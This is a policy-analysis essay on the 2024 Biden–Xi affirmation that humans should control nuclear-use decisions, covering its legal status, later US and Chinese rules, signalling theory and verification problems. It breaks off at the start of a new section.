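Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Whether a text qualifies depends mainly on what the governments intended. A signature is useful evidence of that intention but is not essential. In 1978 the International Court of Justice considered an unsigned joint communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey. The judges knew of no rule preventing a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. They examined its terms and the circumstances and concluded that the prime ministers had not committed their countries to bring their dispute to the court.

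The Lima affirmation has a weaker case for being binding than that communiqué. Biden and Xi issued no joint document, and they affirmed the need for human control without committing to do anything. There is no sign that either government registered the affirmation with the United Nations, as members must do with treaties, or that Biden sought the Senate's consent.

The best argument that the affirmation is binding anyway comes from another of the court's cases. In 1974 the judges held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly announced that it would. A head of state can therefore create an obligation through a public statement, without a treaty or anything in return. But France had announced what it was going to do, and the judges found that it meant to be bound. A similar intention is hard to find in "the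 need to maintain human control", especially since Sullivan told reporters the same day that he had no assurance the next administration would carry it out.

Chinese officials draw the same distinction between treaties and political statements. In July 2024 they asked the other nuclear-weapon states to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use or "to issue a political statement to that effect". They evidently thought a statement would be worth having even without a treaty.

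The Lima sentence is a political commitment, so it lasts only as long as each government chooses to keep it. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 with no duty to observe, renounce or mention it. A treaty would have continued to bind the United States after the change of government, but the difference is smaller in practice because governments can leave treaties too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. It had to give six months' notice each time, whereas Beijing might never learn that an American president had stopped observing the Lima sentence.

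Political statements can also outlast the leaders who made them if successors repeat them. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of five nuclear powers repeated the sentence in 2022, and Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it in a joint declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

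### The American rule that probably lapsed

On 24 October 2024, about three weeks before Lima, Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. To fulfil one of its requirements, his officials wrote the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which lists things agencies must not do with AI. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the nuclear item in its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Agencies must not "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

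The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The October 2024 US framework on AI in national security made that promise an instruction to agencies. Officials have to follow it, but it is executive policy, so any president can withdraw it.

On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not name the framework, but the guidance presumably includes it, since Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out a section of NSM-25. The ban on removing the human from the loop is therefore probably no longer in force, though no official seems to have confirmed this.

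The public text of the new memorandum contains no replacement, because it doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The nearest thing is an instruction that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which Trump defines as a succession of *individuals* who exercise authority, direction and control. A machine that launched missiles on its own would be hard to reconcile with that instruction, but using software to tell the president that an attack was under way, with no analyst checking it, would not obviously violate it.

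Trump also requires AI systems to be controllable, which he defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to having a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can intervene, than a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says NSM-25 was dropped because it was outdated and "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates", so dropping it does not show that the administration wants machines in charge of nuclear weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a commentary by the privacy group EPIC, objects mainly to the loss of guidance on civil liberties. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which would have been early September, and officials might well have put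 a rule on nuclear command there. If they did, the United States still has its rule, but nobody outside the government can read it.

The Pentagon first published the human-in-the-loop promise as nuclear policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. That review is a separate document, and Trump did not mention it in June. It is unclear whether his administration considers itself bound by a review written under Biden.

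### What Congress has enacted

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets policy for the US armed forces, addresses AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638. It became law in December 2024, and a president can't rescind a statute. The section is titled "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It begins with Congress's views on useful applications of AI, such as modelling how warheads work, and then states that it is the policy of the United States that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards".

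Section 1638 lists three things that AI could affect: how the weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The last of these protects the stage after the decision, when a launch crew carries out the order, which the Lima sentence doesn't cover. Neither section 1638 nor the Lima sentence requires a human to check the information on which the president decides.

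Supporters have described Section 1638 as stronger than it is. *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, presents it as a directive that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", but the policy statement contains neither "must" nor "meaningful". *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, another advocacy group, which helped to draft the section, claims that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making and that it is the first American policy on AI in nuclear command. The 2022 promise came earlier, and a statement that something "should not" happen ensures very little without a prohibition, penalty or limit on spending. Section 1638 is law because both houses passed it and the president signed it, but its content is a statement of intent.

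The act for the following year seems to have added nothing. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, a review of its nuclear provisions by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers subjects such as the minimum number of land-based missiles and a programme to develop new warheads faster. The legal research group LawAI listed five notable provisions on AI, including one on waivers for autonomous weapons. Neither the review nor the list mentions AI in nuclear command, although an act of this size could contain something that both left out.

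Congress is now considering a Senate Armed Services Committee bill for fiscal 2027 that would forbid the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This would make the Lima principle American law, with almost the same narrow scope. The bill would not stop the armed forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

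The prohibition may not survive. In July, the House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, which Liang describes as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. The Senate has not taken up its committee's bill since a procedural vote failed, 50 to 46, the same month. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing published on 17 November by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff are negotiating a compromise and that both bills expire if Congress hasn't passed one by 3 January 2027. Work would then start again under Democratic control. The clause would have a good chance of returning, because Senator Jack Reed, whose bill was the model for much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee.

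### The Pentagon's directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, is the Pentagon's standing policy on autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it.

The directive would matter for a weapon that picked its own targets in flight, but much less for how a president learns of an attack or which options he sees. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst in the article calls a "big change". If the analyst is right, the directive has mostly not covered the software that drafts plans.

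Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by mid-November. The revision could loosen or tighten the policy, since Trump asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI in weapons while complaining that bureaucracy had slowed it.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was not about nuclear weapons, but if suppliers can't impose limits, the law determines what the armed forces may do with a model, and section 1638 is so far the only such law covering nuclear decisions.

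| American text | Operative words | What kind of rule it is | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Pentagon policy | under revision |
| Framework under NSM-25, October 2024 | agencies must not "remove a human 'in the loop'" | presidential policy | probably rescinded |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | statute, but only a statement of policy | in force |
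| NSPM-11, June 2026 | AI systems must "respect the chain of command" | presidential policy | in force, with a classified annex ordered |
| Senate committee bill, June 2026 | no AI in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | proposed statute with a prohibition | not passed |

### What China has published

In November 2025, China issued a white paper on arms control, its first since 2005 and its fullest official text since the Lima meeting. It is also China's first statement on nuclear policy since outsiders learned how fast its arsenal was growing, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. A white paper states government policy but is not law.

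*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025) repeats the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It describes command of the nuclear forces as "highly centralized", with units strictly following the orders of the Central Military Commission, and claims that strict regulations and "reliable technical means" prevent any unauthorised or accidental launch.

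Human control of weapons comes up in a different chapter, on military AI. There the government wants human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapons systems to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The chapter doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and the section on nuclear policy doesn't mention AI. The call for human control could be read to cover nuclear missiles, since they are presumably relevant weapons systems, but Beijing did not make that connection.

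The stated purpose of preventing unauthorised actions also suggests what Beijing means by human control. Beijing seems to fear a weapon that acts without orders, which fits the priority Chinese leaders have long given to strict central command. Unlike the American formula of 2022, the Chinese wording does not address the case of a leader who gives an authorised order because software has misled him.

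Neither the nuclear section nor the AI chapter of the white paper mentions Lima. This is a little surprising, because the white paper lists other political statements about nuclear weapons. It includes the June 1998 declaration that China and the United States would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, and it claims credit for the 2022 joint statement of the five nuclear powers. Perhaps Beijing considers the Lima sentence part of its AI diplomacy. It may also not have wanted to publicize a recent agreement with a country that the white paper repeatedly attacks as "a certain country". No public Chinese text appears to turn the sentence into doctrine.

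### No first use and launch on warning

China's apparent move towards launch on warning is the change in its doctrine most likely to affect human control. The evidence for this move still comes mainly from the United States. The white paper adds a little, because Beijing writes there that it is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". A country that planned to retaliate only after incoming warheads exploded would need less warning and speed, though it would still want some of both, for instance to move mobile launchers out of danger.

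In the white paper, China promises "striking only after being attacked", but does not specify whether it would wait for an incoming missile to land before firing. On a strict reading, an attack happens when a warhead explodes. A looser reading counts the enemy's launch as an attack, which would let China fire on warning and still claim that it had struck second. Chinese strategists were arguing over this years ago, and their government has left both readings open.

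The Lima affirmation does not restrict China's choice of whether to adopt launch on warning. A leader who launches on warning still makes a human decision, so China could comply fully while moving to a posture that leaves Xi a few minutes to decide based on sensor readings. The United States already has this option. If the two governments had wanted to protect human judgement more broadly, an obvious subject to address would have been how much time leaders have to decide, though each government would have had to make concessions.

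### Did Lima change anything?

There is no public evidence that either government changed its nuclear forces, procedures or doctrine because of the Lima affirmation. The American promise dates from 2022 and the stronger framework from the month before the meeting, so neither can have resulted from it. Officials were negotiating the affirmation with Beijing while others finished the framework, so those two may have come out of the same effort.

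Section 1638 is the most plausible exception, because Congress passed it a few weeks after the affirmation, but it probably originated earlier. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the section's requirement of human action to the position Biden and Xi had taken. However, Encode attributes the section to "extensive engagement" with the armed services committees of both houses, which is unlikely to have started and finished in three weeks. The section's wording also has little in common with the Lima sentence. The proposed ban in the 2027 bill has an older origin too, in a bill that members of both parties introduced in 2023.

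Since Lima, the public American rules on the information a president receives have become weaker. The Senate clause, if passed, would strengthen the rules on the decision to use nuclear weapons and bring American law close to what Biden and Xi affirmed, though apparently by coincidence.

China's white paper continues a position on human control of weapons that experts had already heard from Chinese diplomats at the UN before the Lima meeting. Xi's affirmation may have changed something in secret, for example by giving more influence to Chinese officers who distrust automation or by leading someone to cancel a project. Outsiders would not know, and there is no particular reason to think it happened.

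Both governments also have their own reasons to keep the final decision in human hands. In the United States, even some people who want much more military AI support human control. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, urges the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably bring more risk than benefit. China's leaders have spent decades keeping warheads apart from missiles, so they seem unlikely to hand control of them to software. Human control is therefore fairly secure for now, for reasons largely unrelated to the Lima affirmation.

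### What an outsider could check

China and the United States would each have difficulty verifying that the other was keeping its word. Traditional arms control mostly concerns objects that satellites can photograph and inspectors can count, while human control depends on software and procedure. The same console, with the same officer at it, could belong to a system that waits for his approval or to one that goes ahead if he does nothing for 30 seconds.

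Inspectors could verify more if they could read the code, but no government is likely to let them. Anyone who understood NC3 software well enough to verify it would also know where to attack it. The host could also install a different version after the inspectors left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, concludes that verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections" and that international limits on AI in military nuclear systems are therefore unlikely. Lima is a partial counterexample because the two governments did reach an agreement, but they could do so because it included no checks. That tends to support the article's conclusion about stricter limits.

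States still lack a shared definition of human control, a gap SIPRI identified, so even an inspector with full access would have no agreed standard for judging whether a system passes.

In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, FAS warns that countries may misread one another's doctrines or be unable to verify that humans control the other side's weapons. In a crisis, a government that suspected its rival of automating retaliation might act on the suspicion even if it was false.

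Published doctrine is the easiest partial check. It can't prove what a command system does, but outsiders can compare it over time. They know that the American ban on removing the human from the loop has probably lapsed only because the White House published both the rule and the order that withdrew its parent memorandum. China prefers this kind of openness. Its government argues in the white paper that transparency about "intentions and policies" is the most practical sort and that each country should decide voluntarily what to reveal. Rust (2025) writes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that greater openness about the arsenal "was never likely". But Beijing hasn't described who must approve a warning before it reaches Xi, although it could do so without revealing anything about its warheads and this is the kind of policy statement it claims to favour.

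A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, goes further and proposes that states replace promises of human control with a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. It argues that AI can introduce hidden errors and outpace human supervision even when a person remains in the loop, so the presence of a person is a poor measure of safety.

A number is attractive because it would reflect the human and the machine together. The illustrative warning system described earlier raises a false alarm about once every two years. If leaders had a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting on each alarm, the yearly probability of an accidental launch would be about one in 1,900. Halving either the false-alarm rate or the chance of acting on an alarm would halve the risk.

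The figures would be hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a system's false-alarm rate is below one in a million checks, testers need about three million checks in a row without a false alarm, which takes nearly six years at one check a minute. Simulations are faster, but they show only how the software handles the attacks and accidents that someone thought to simulate. Testers can't realistically measure the chance that a frightened leader would believe a false alarm. A numerical limit would therefore be more useful as a standard for each country's own engineers than as something the other country could verify.

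The two governments could still compare how they test AI. Trump's memorandum requires standard methods for testing and validating national security AI, with publication "where appropriate". American experts could discuss the unclassified parts of these methods with Chinese counterparts without showing them any code, including how they test for rare events and what they do when two sensors disagree. Each side would learn whether the other takes the problem seriously, but would have to trust that the real system had gone through the same tests.

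Exercises could show whether staff ever reject the software's output, which documents can't. A military could run drills with false warnings and record how often officers caught them and how long they took. Sharing even a summary with a rival would be awkward, because poor results would expose a weakness and the rival would find good results hard to believe. Domestic overseers are better placed to use such records. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository of failures and near misses in military AI, which members of Congress could examine in private. China has no comparable oversight body outside the party and the armed forces.

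Other proposals aim to reduce false alarms but would not verify human control. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, considers a law requiring a human in the loop essential but insufficient, and also proposes confidence-building measures with China and joint systems for notifying missile launches. China already has a notification agreement with Russia, and it told several countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. If China and the United States regularly notified each other of launches, officers on both sides would have a reason to doubt a warning that coincided with an announced test.

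Each country can also reduce the risk from its own AI without waiting for the other. The Texas National Security Review article recommends limiting AI to uses where people have time to review the output, where there are clear criteria for judging it, and where a failure can be isolated. By these standards, AI could check maintenance records but should not interpret a missile warning with ten minutes left. Experts at a workshop that FAS (2026) reported on also saw considerable room for policy to reduce the dangers of AI in nuclear command.

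Intelligence agencies can also watch for physical signs. If China began keeping warheads on its missiles or launched many more warning satellites, U.S. analysts could infer that Chinese leaders expected to decide faster. They could learn a good deal about how much time Xi would have to decide, but very little about the information he would get from software.

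## Is the affirmation costless and merely symbolic?

Hardly anyone seems to have called the Lima affirmation "costless" or "cheap talk" in print. Most writers welcome it but say it is too little. The Center for AI Policy, in *Biden and Xi's statement on AI and nuclear is just the tip*, warned that the statement was not binding and might never lead to a formal agreement. Readers have to piece together the harsher case, that the two governments gave up nothing and the affirmation changed nothing, from separate objections, some of which come from its supporters and some from before the meeting.

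### A promise nobody wanted to break

Joe Wang, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, made the simplest objection a year before Lima, though he meant it as encouragement. He told Breaking Defense that an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons seemed like "the lowest-hanging fruit", because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control them. If he was right, Biden and Xi gave up nothing by affirming human control, because neither wanted to hand the decision to AI.

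This view has a good deal of support. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, "no serious proposal has emerged" to let a computer decide on a launch, and the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes is a caricature. Months before Lima, Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thought that China already agreed with the United States. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, he cites a UN speech in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that countries should keep relevant weapon systems "under human control at all times". Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody was about to hand the decision to AI.

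Sullivan responded in 2026 that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government, especially on security. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) describes the affirmation as the first step of its kind between the two countries on nuclear arms and AI, two subjects on which they had made little progress. China also resisted the principle for more than a year, even though it seems to have accepted it.

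Wang and Sullivan can both be right, because Wang was describing what governments want and Sullivan was describing what they will agree to in public. But the difficulty of reaching an agreement doesn't make it more restrictive, since diplomats can spend months negotiating a sentence that requires nothing of either side.

### A concession Washington had already made

After the Woodside summit, Lawfare argued that the United States would not have to "give up" anything to make a joint commitment, because it had already made the same commitment on its own. This was still true when Biden and Xi met in Lima.

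Washington wanted China's promise but had no reason to concede more than necessary to get it. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department said that statements by China and Russia would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Three of the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, had already promised human control. In June 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* listed commitments from every P5 state except Russia, though China's covered less than the American and French ones.

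Sullivan's case for the sentence rests partly on Russia's absence, because agreeing to it set China apart from Russia. An analyst quoted in the GZERO Media article thought Russia might want to make the issue part of a wider security negotiation with the United States, whereas China agreed without waiting for one. But the sentence did little to separate the two countries. They had already split over military AI at the UN, and nothing suggests that the Lima sentence changed Russia's position. Even if it had isolated Russia, that diplomatic gain would not have made any warning system safer.

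The joint promise also gives each government a text to cite if the other breaks it. When Trump withdrew Biden's rules on AI in 2026, China had little standing to complain because it had no agreement with Washington about them. But if an American president let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons, Xi could quote the statement he and Biden affirmed, and an American president could do the same if Xi broke the promise. This would embarrass the government that broke it at most, but if that government had made the promise alone, its rival couldn't do even that.

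### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify or enforce it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such talk can convey more when the two sides' interests match more closely. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can settle who goes first with a wave, because both want to avoid a crash. But a poker player gains nothing by announcing a strong hand, because he would announce one whether he had it or not.

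A costly signal is something a bluffer would be less willing to do than an honest party. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways for a government to send one. It can sink costs upfront, for instance by mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment that would be damaging to abandon, perhaps because voters would punish a leader who backed down.

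Biden and Xi gave up no weapons, projects or money when they made the affirmation in Lima. They also risked little politically if they later went back on it, since Biden was leaving office and Xi doesn't face voters.

Sullivan's account suggests that agreeing to the sentence was difficult for Beijing, because it had to overcome its suspicion of American proposals and step away from Russia. But this difficulty reveals little about China's plans for its nuclear forces. Irritating Moscow would hurt China about as much whether or not it secretly intended to automate launch. A promise that is hard to make is more believable only if it is even harder to make for a government that means to break it. China's willingness to annoy Russia is better evidence that it wanted to work with the United States.

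### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival state plans to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. A state with no such plan would always pledge human control, and a state with the plan would do so 90% of the time, because lying is easy.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 states plan to automate nuclear launch, and that 90 of those would pledge to keep humans in control, as would all of the other 900. Then 90 of the 990 states that pledged, or about 9.1%, would be planning to automate launch. Hearing the pledge should lower an analyst's estimate that a state has such a plan only from 10% to 9.1%, so the analyst should be almost as worried as before.

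Now suppose something makes lying harder, such as a high chance of exposure, so that a state with the plan would make the pledge only 30% of the time. Then 30 of the 930 states that pledged would have the plan, or about 3.2%. The analyst learns much more from the pledge in this case than in the first, even though the wording is the same.

China, however, refused for about a year before it agreed. In the example so far, a state with no plan to automate launch always makes the pledge, so a single refusal would prove that a state had such a plan. That conclusion is too strong for China, which had several other reasons to refuse. A more realistic example would include states that have no such plan but still refuse at first, because they distrust the country asking or fear what it will ask for next.

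Suppose 60% of the 900 honest states and 80% of the 100 states with the plan refuse for a year. The states that refuse are then 540 honest ones and 80 with the plan, so a refusal raises the analyst's estimate that a state has the plan from 10% to about 12.9%. If these states are asked again and respond at the original rates, the final estimates are higher than they would have been without the refusal.

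| How often a state with the plan would make the pledge | Estimate if it pledges at once | Estimate if it refuses for a year, then pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

In the top row, a refusal followed by an easy pledge leaves the analyst slightly more worried than at the start. This assumes that states planning to automate launch refuse more often than other states. If both refuse equally often, the analyst learns nothing from the refusal, and the estimates return to 9.1% and 3.2%. That is probably closer to China's case, because its most likely reasons for holding back had nothing to do with automating launch.

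The 90% figure seems nearer the truth, which would make the sentence weak evidence of either country's intentions. An optimist might prefer the 30% figure because Beijing refused for a year, which could also mean that it doesn't make such promises lightly. But China agreed when the text covered only the final decision and Biden had two months left in office, so it may have waited until the promise committed it to little.

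Biden and Xi may not have had much to reveal. An analyst who began with a 1% estimate, which fits Wang's view better than 10% does, would end at about 0.9%. The two leaders were more like the two drivers than the poker player, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake and each had good reason to let the other know it.

### A breach that nobody would see

Saltini and Pan object in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that even if every nuclear-armed state promised human control, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments". Either government could secretly automate launch while continuing to affirm human control. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter nuclear command system secret for years.

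Sullivan accepts that verification is a problem and concludes that AI needs a more inventive kind of diplomacy than arms control, starting now. His argument supports continued talks, but it doesn't make the Lima affirmation any easier to verify.

A better answer is that cheating matters only if someone is tempted to cheat. If Wang is right that nobody wants a machine to make the decision, inspections would add little. If a government does want that, getting it to publicly promise not to do it was more of an achievement than Wang's argument implies. The two objections are consistent, but the more a critic relies on one, the weaker the other becomes.

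A government that automated retaliation to deter its rivals would also have some reason to tell them, because a system they have never heard of can't deter them. Moscow's long silence about Perimeter shows that governments don't always reason this way.

The affirmation may be more useful inside each government than between them. An officer or engineer who objected to an automated system could point out that their own leader had affirmed the need for human control. No one is known to have done so, and in China it would be risky unless Xi still held that view.

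### The 2015 cyber pledge

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue for talks with China but expect sceptics to object that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China. They concede that Beijing has a "poor record complying with previous bilateral commitments" and cite the 2015 cybersecurity deal as an example.

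In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. Like the Lima affirmation, this was a political commitment. The security firm FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have been the only cause. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the pledge. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

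The Lima affirmation is harder to enforce than the 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi against commercial cyber theft. Hacking leaves traces that victims and security firms can find, so Washington could accuse Beijing and produce evidence. It would have much less evidence if it suspected China of automating a launch decision. The Obama administration had also been considering sanctions on Chinese companies before Xi's visit, which gave Beijing a reason to make the pledge and perhaps to keep it for a while. There was no similar threat behind the Lima affirmation.

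In another way the comparison is too harsh. The 2015 pledge required China to stop hacking that profited its companies. To honor the Lima sentence, China has to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and giving up that control would endanger its own leaders. China's record on hacking is a good reason to doubt promises that go against its interests, but a weaker reason to doubt one that serves them.

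Stokes and Remler answer the sceptics differently. They argue that the United States already has a settled policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press China to behave responsibly without accepting new limits on American forces. This was easier to argue when they wrote in May 2026 than after Trump began rewriting that policy in June. The sceptics also have a point that the constraints are unequal, since Congress and the press might expose an American breach of the Lima affirmation, while China has no comparable check on its armed forces.

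Each side doubts that the other will keep its promises. According to the Lowy Institute, Xi warned in Lima that if the United States "always says one thing but does another", it would damage its own image and undermine trust. The institute read this partly as a message to the incoming Trump administration, which had abandoned many international agreements in its first term.

### The less likely danger

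Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, makes the strongest objection to the affirmation. He is a retired lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use AI to analyse drone footage. He thinks that giving a machine authority to launch is among the gravest risks of AI but also "relatively easy to proscribe". He believes the consensus against it "overshadows" the harder problem that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they act on.

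That information can also come from software outside the nuclear system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to help write an ordinary assessment of a rival's intentions. Other staff might then use the assessment to prepare nuclear options without knowing that a model helped write it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which the Lima affirmation doesn't require.

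A false alarm in November 1979 shows how a leader could keep control of the decision and still be badly misled. Someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains the data a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have realised the warning was false.

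Saltini and Pan compare promises of human control to early rules for nuclear power stations. American regulators used to require particular safety features without working out how likely each kind of accident was. By 1986 they had added a target that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large release of radioactive material. A promise of human control is like the older rules because it requires one safety feature, a person, but sets no target for the safety of the whole system.

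Saltini and Pan imagine software that falsely reports a missile attack. A second system may catch the error, or an operator may check the original data. If both fail, the false report moves up the chain and shapes the strike options the leader sees. They conclude that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without a measured limit on the risk.

Some descriptions of the Lima affirmation show signs of that illusion. The Star's headline, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), presents an affirmed need as a promise. CNAS likewise says Xi agreed "to ensure" that humans would always make the final decision. Even Shanahan cites the affirmation as evidence of a consensus on the "authorization or execution" of a launch, although it doesn't mention execution. None of this proves that anyone has neglected the other risks as a result,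 and the specialists who criticise the affirmation mostly use it to ask for more.

Shanahan nonetheless calls the Biden–Xi agreement part of "an important beginning". He argues that without agreements or norms, some state is more likely to build AI directly into its nuclear command system. It makes sense to rule out the worst use of AI first, even if it is also the least likely. Perry World House notes that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so rules that governments agree on now could still influence how they use it.

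Others treat the affirmation as a starting point. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed on no definitions and no means of holding each other to account. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), calls the Lima sentence "an encouraging precedent" and argues that in practice it should mean that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. By that standard, a leader who approved a machine's recommendation in three minutes, unable to question it, would not be in control.

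Sullivan, who negotiated the Lima agreement and has an interest in its reputation, wrote that it showed the two countries could engage in "constructive risk management" while competing. People with no part in the talks have used it much as he hoped. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, proposes building on the agreement with an official dialogue on military AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, even claimed that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions generally, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

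It is less clear that an easy agreement makes a hard one more likely. A government could respond to a request for stricter rules by pointing out that it has already affirmed human control. RSIS's *AI NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (October 2025) judged it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit AI in their nuclear command systems, even if they continued to uphold the Lima affirmation. Wang had likewise expected their interests to align less closely on conventional weapons. Both countries' armed forces want AI for faster warning and better targeting, so the next agreement would require them to give up something they value.

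## What have the two governments done with it since?

Neither government appears to have repeated the Lima affirmation in a public document since Biden left office in January 2025, and neither has disowned it. Donald Trump and Xi have met four times since then. After the fourth meeting, in Shenzhen in November 2026, an American official said the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but no published text confirms this.

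### A year without talks

The two governments held no official talks on AI risks in 2025. As of May 2026, their last formal session was still the one in Geneva in May 2024, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The article says Geneva "produced" the Lima agreement, but this probably overstates the session's role, since the agreement more likely came from Sullivan's talks with Wang Yi. Sullivan left office with Biden, and no one is known to have taken up the subject with Wang since.

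Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. CNAS reports that China raised AI there as a general area for cooperation, but that the two sides did not discuss it in depth and had held no follow-up talks by early May 2026. In 2023 and 2024, the Americans had been the ones to raise the subject. No one has reported that either side mentioned nuclear command in Busan.

Trump was willing to discuss nuclear weapons and had called for arms control talks with China and Russia. Repeating one sentence about human control would have fitted that aim and required almost nothing of him. The most likely explanation for why he didn't is that trade dominated the relationship and nobody in the new administration had a stake in Biden's sentence. China's arms control white paper, published a month after the Busan meeting, didn't mention the Lima affirmation either.

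Chinese specialists kept asking for talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the two governments to revive their official dialogue. A month later in Munich, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

### Talks resume on other subjects

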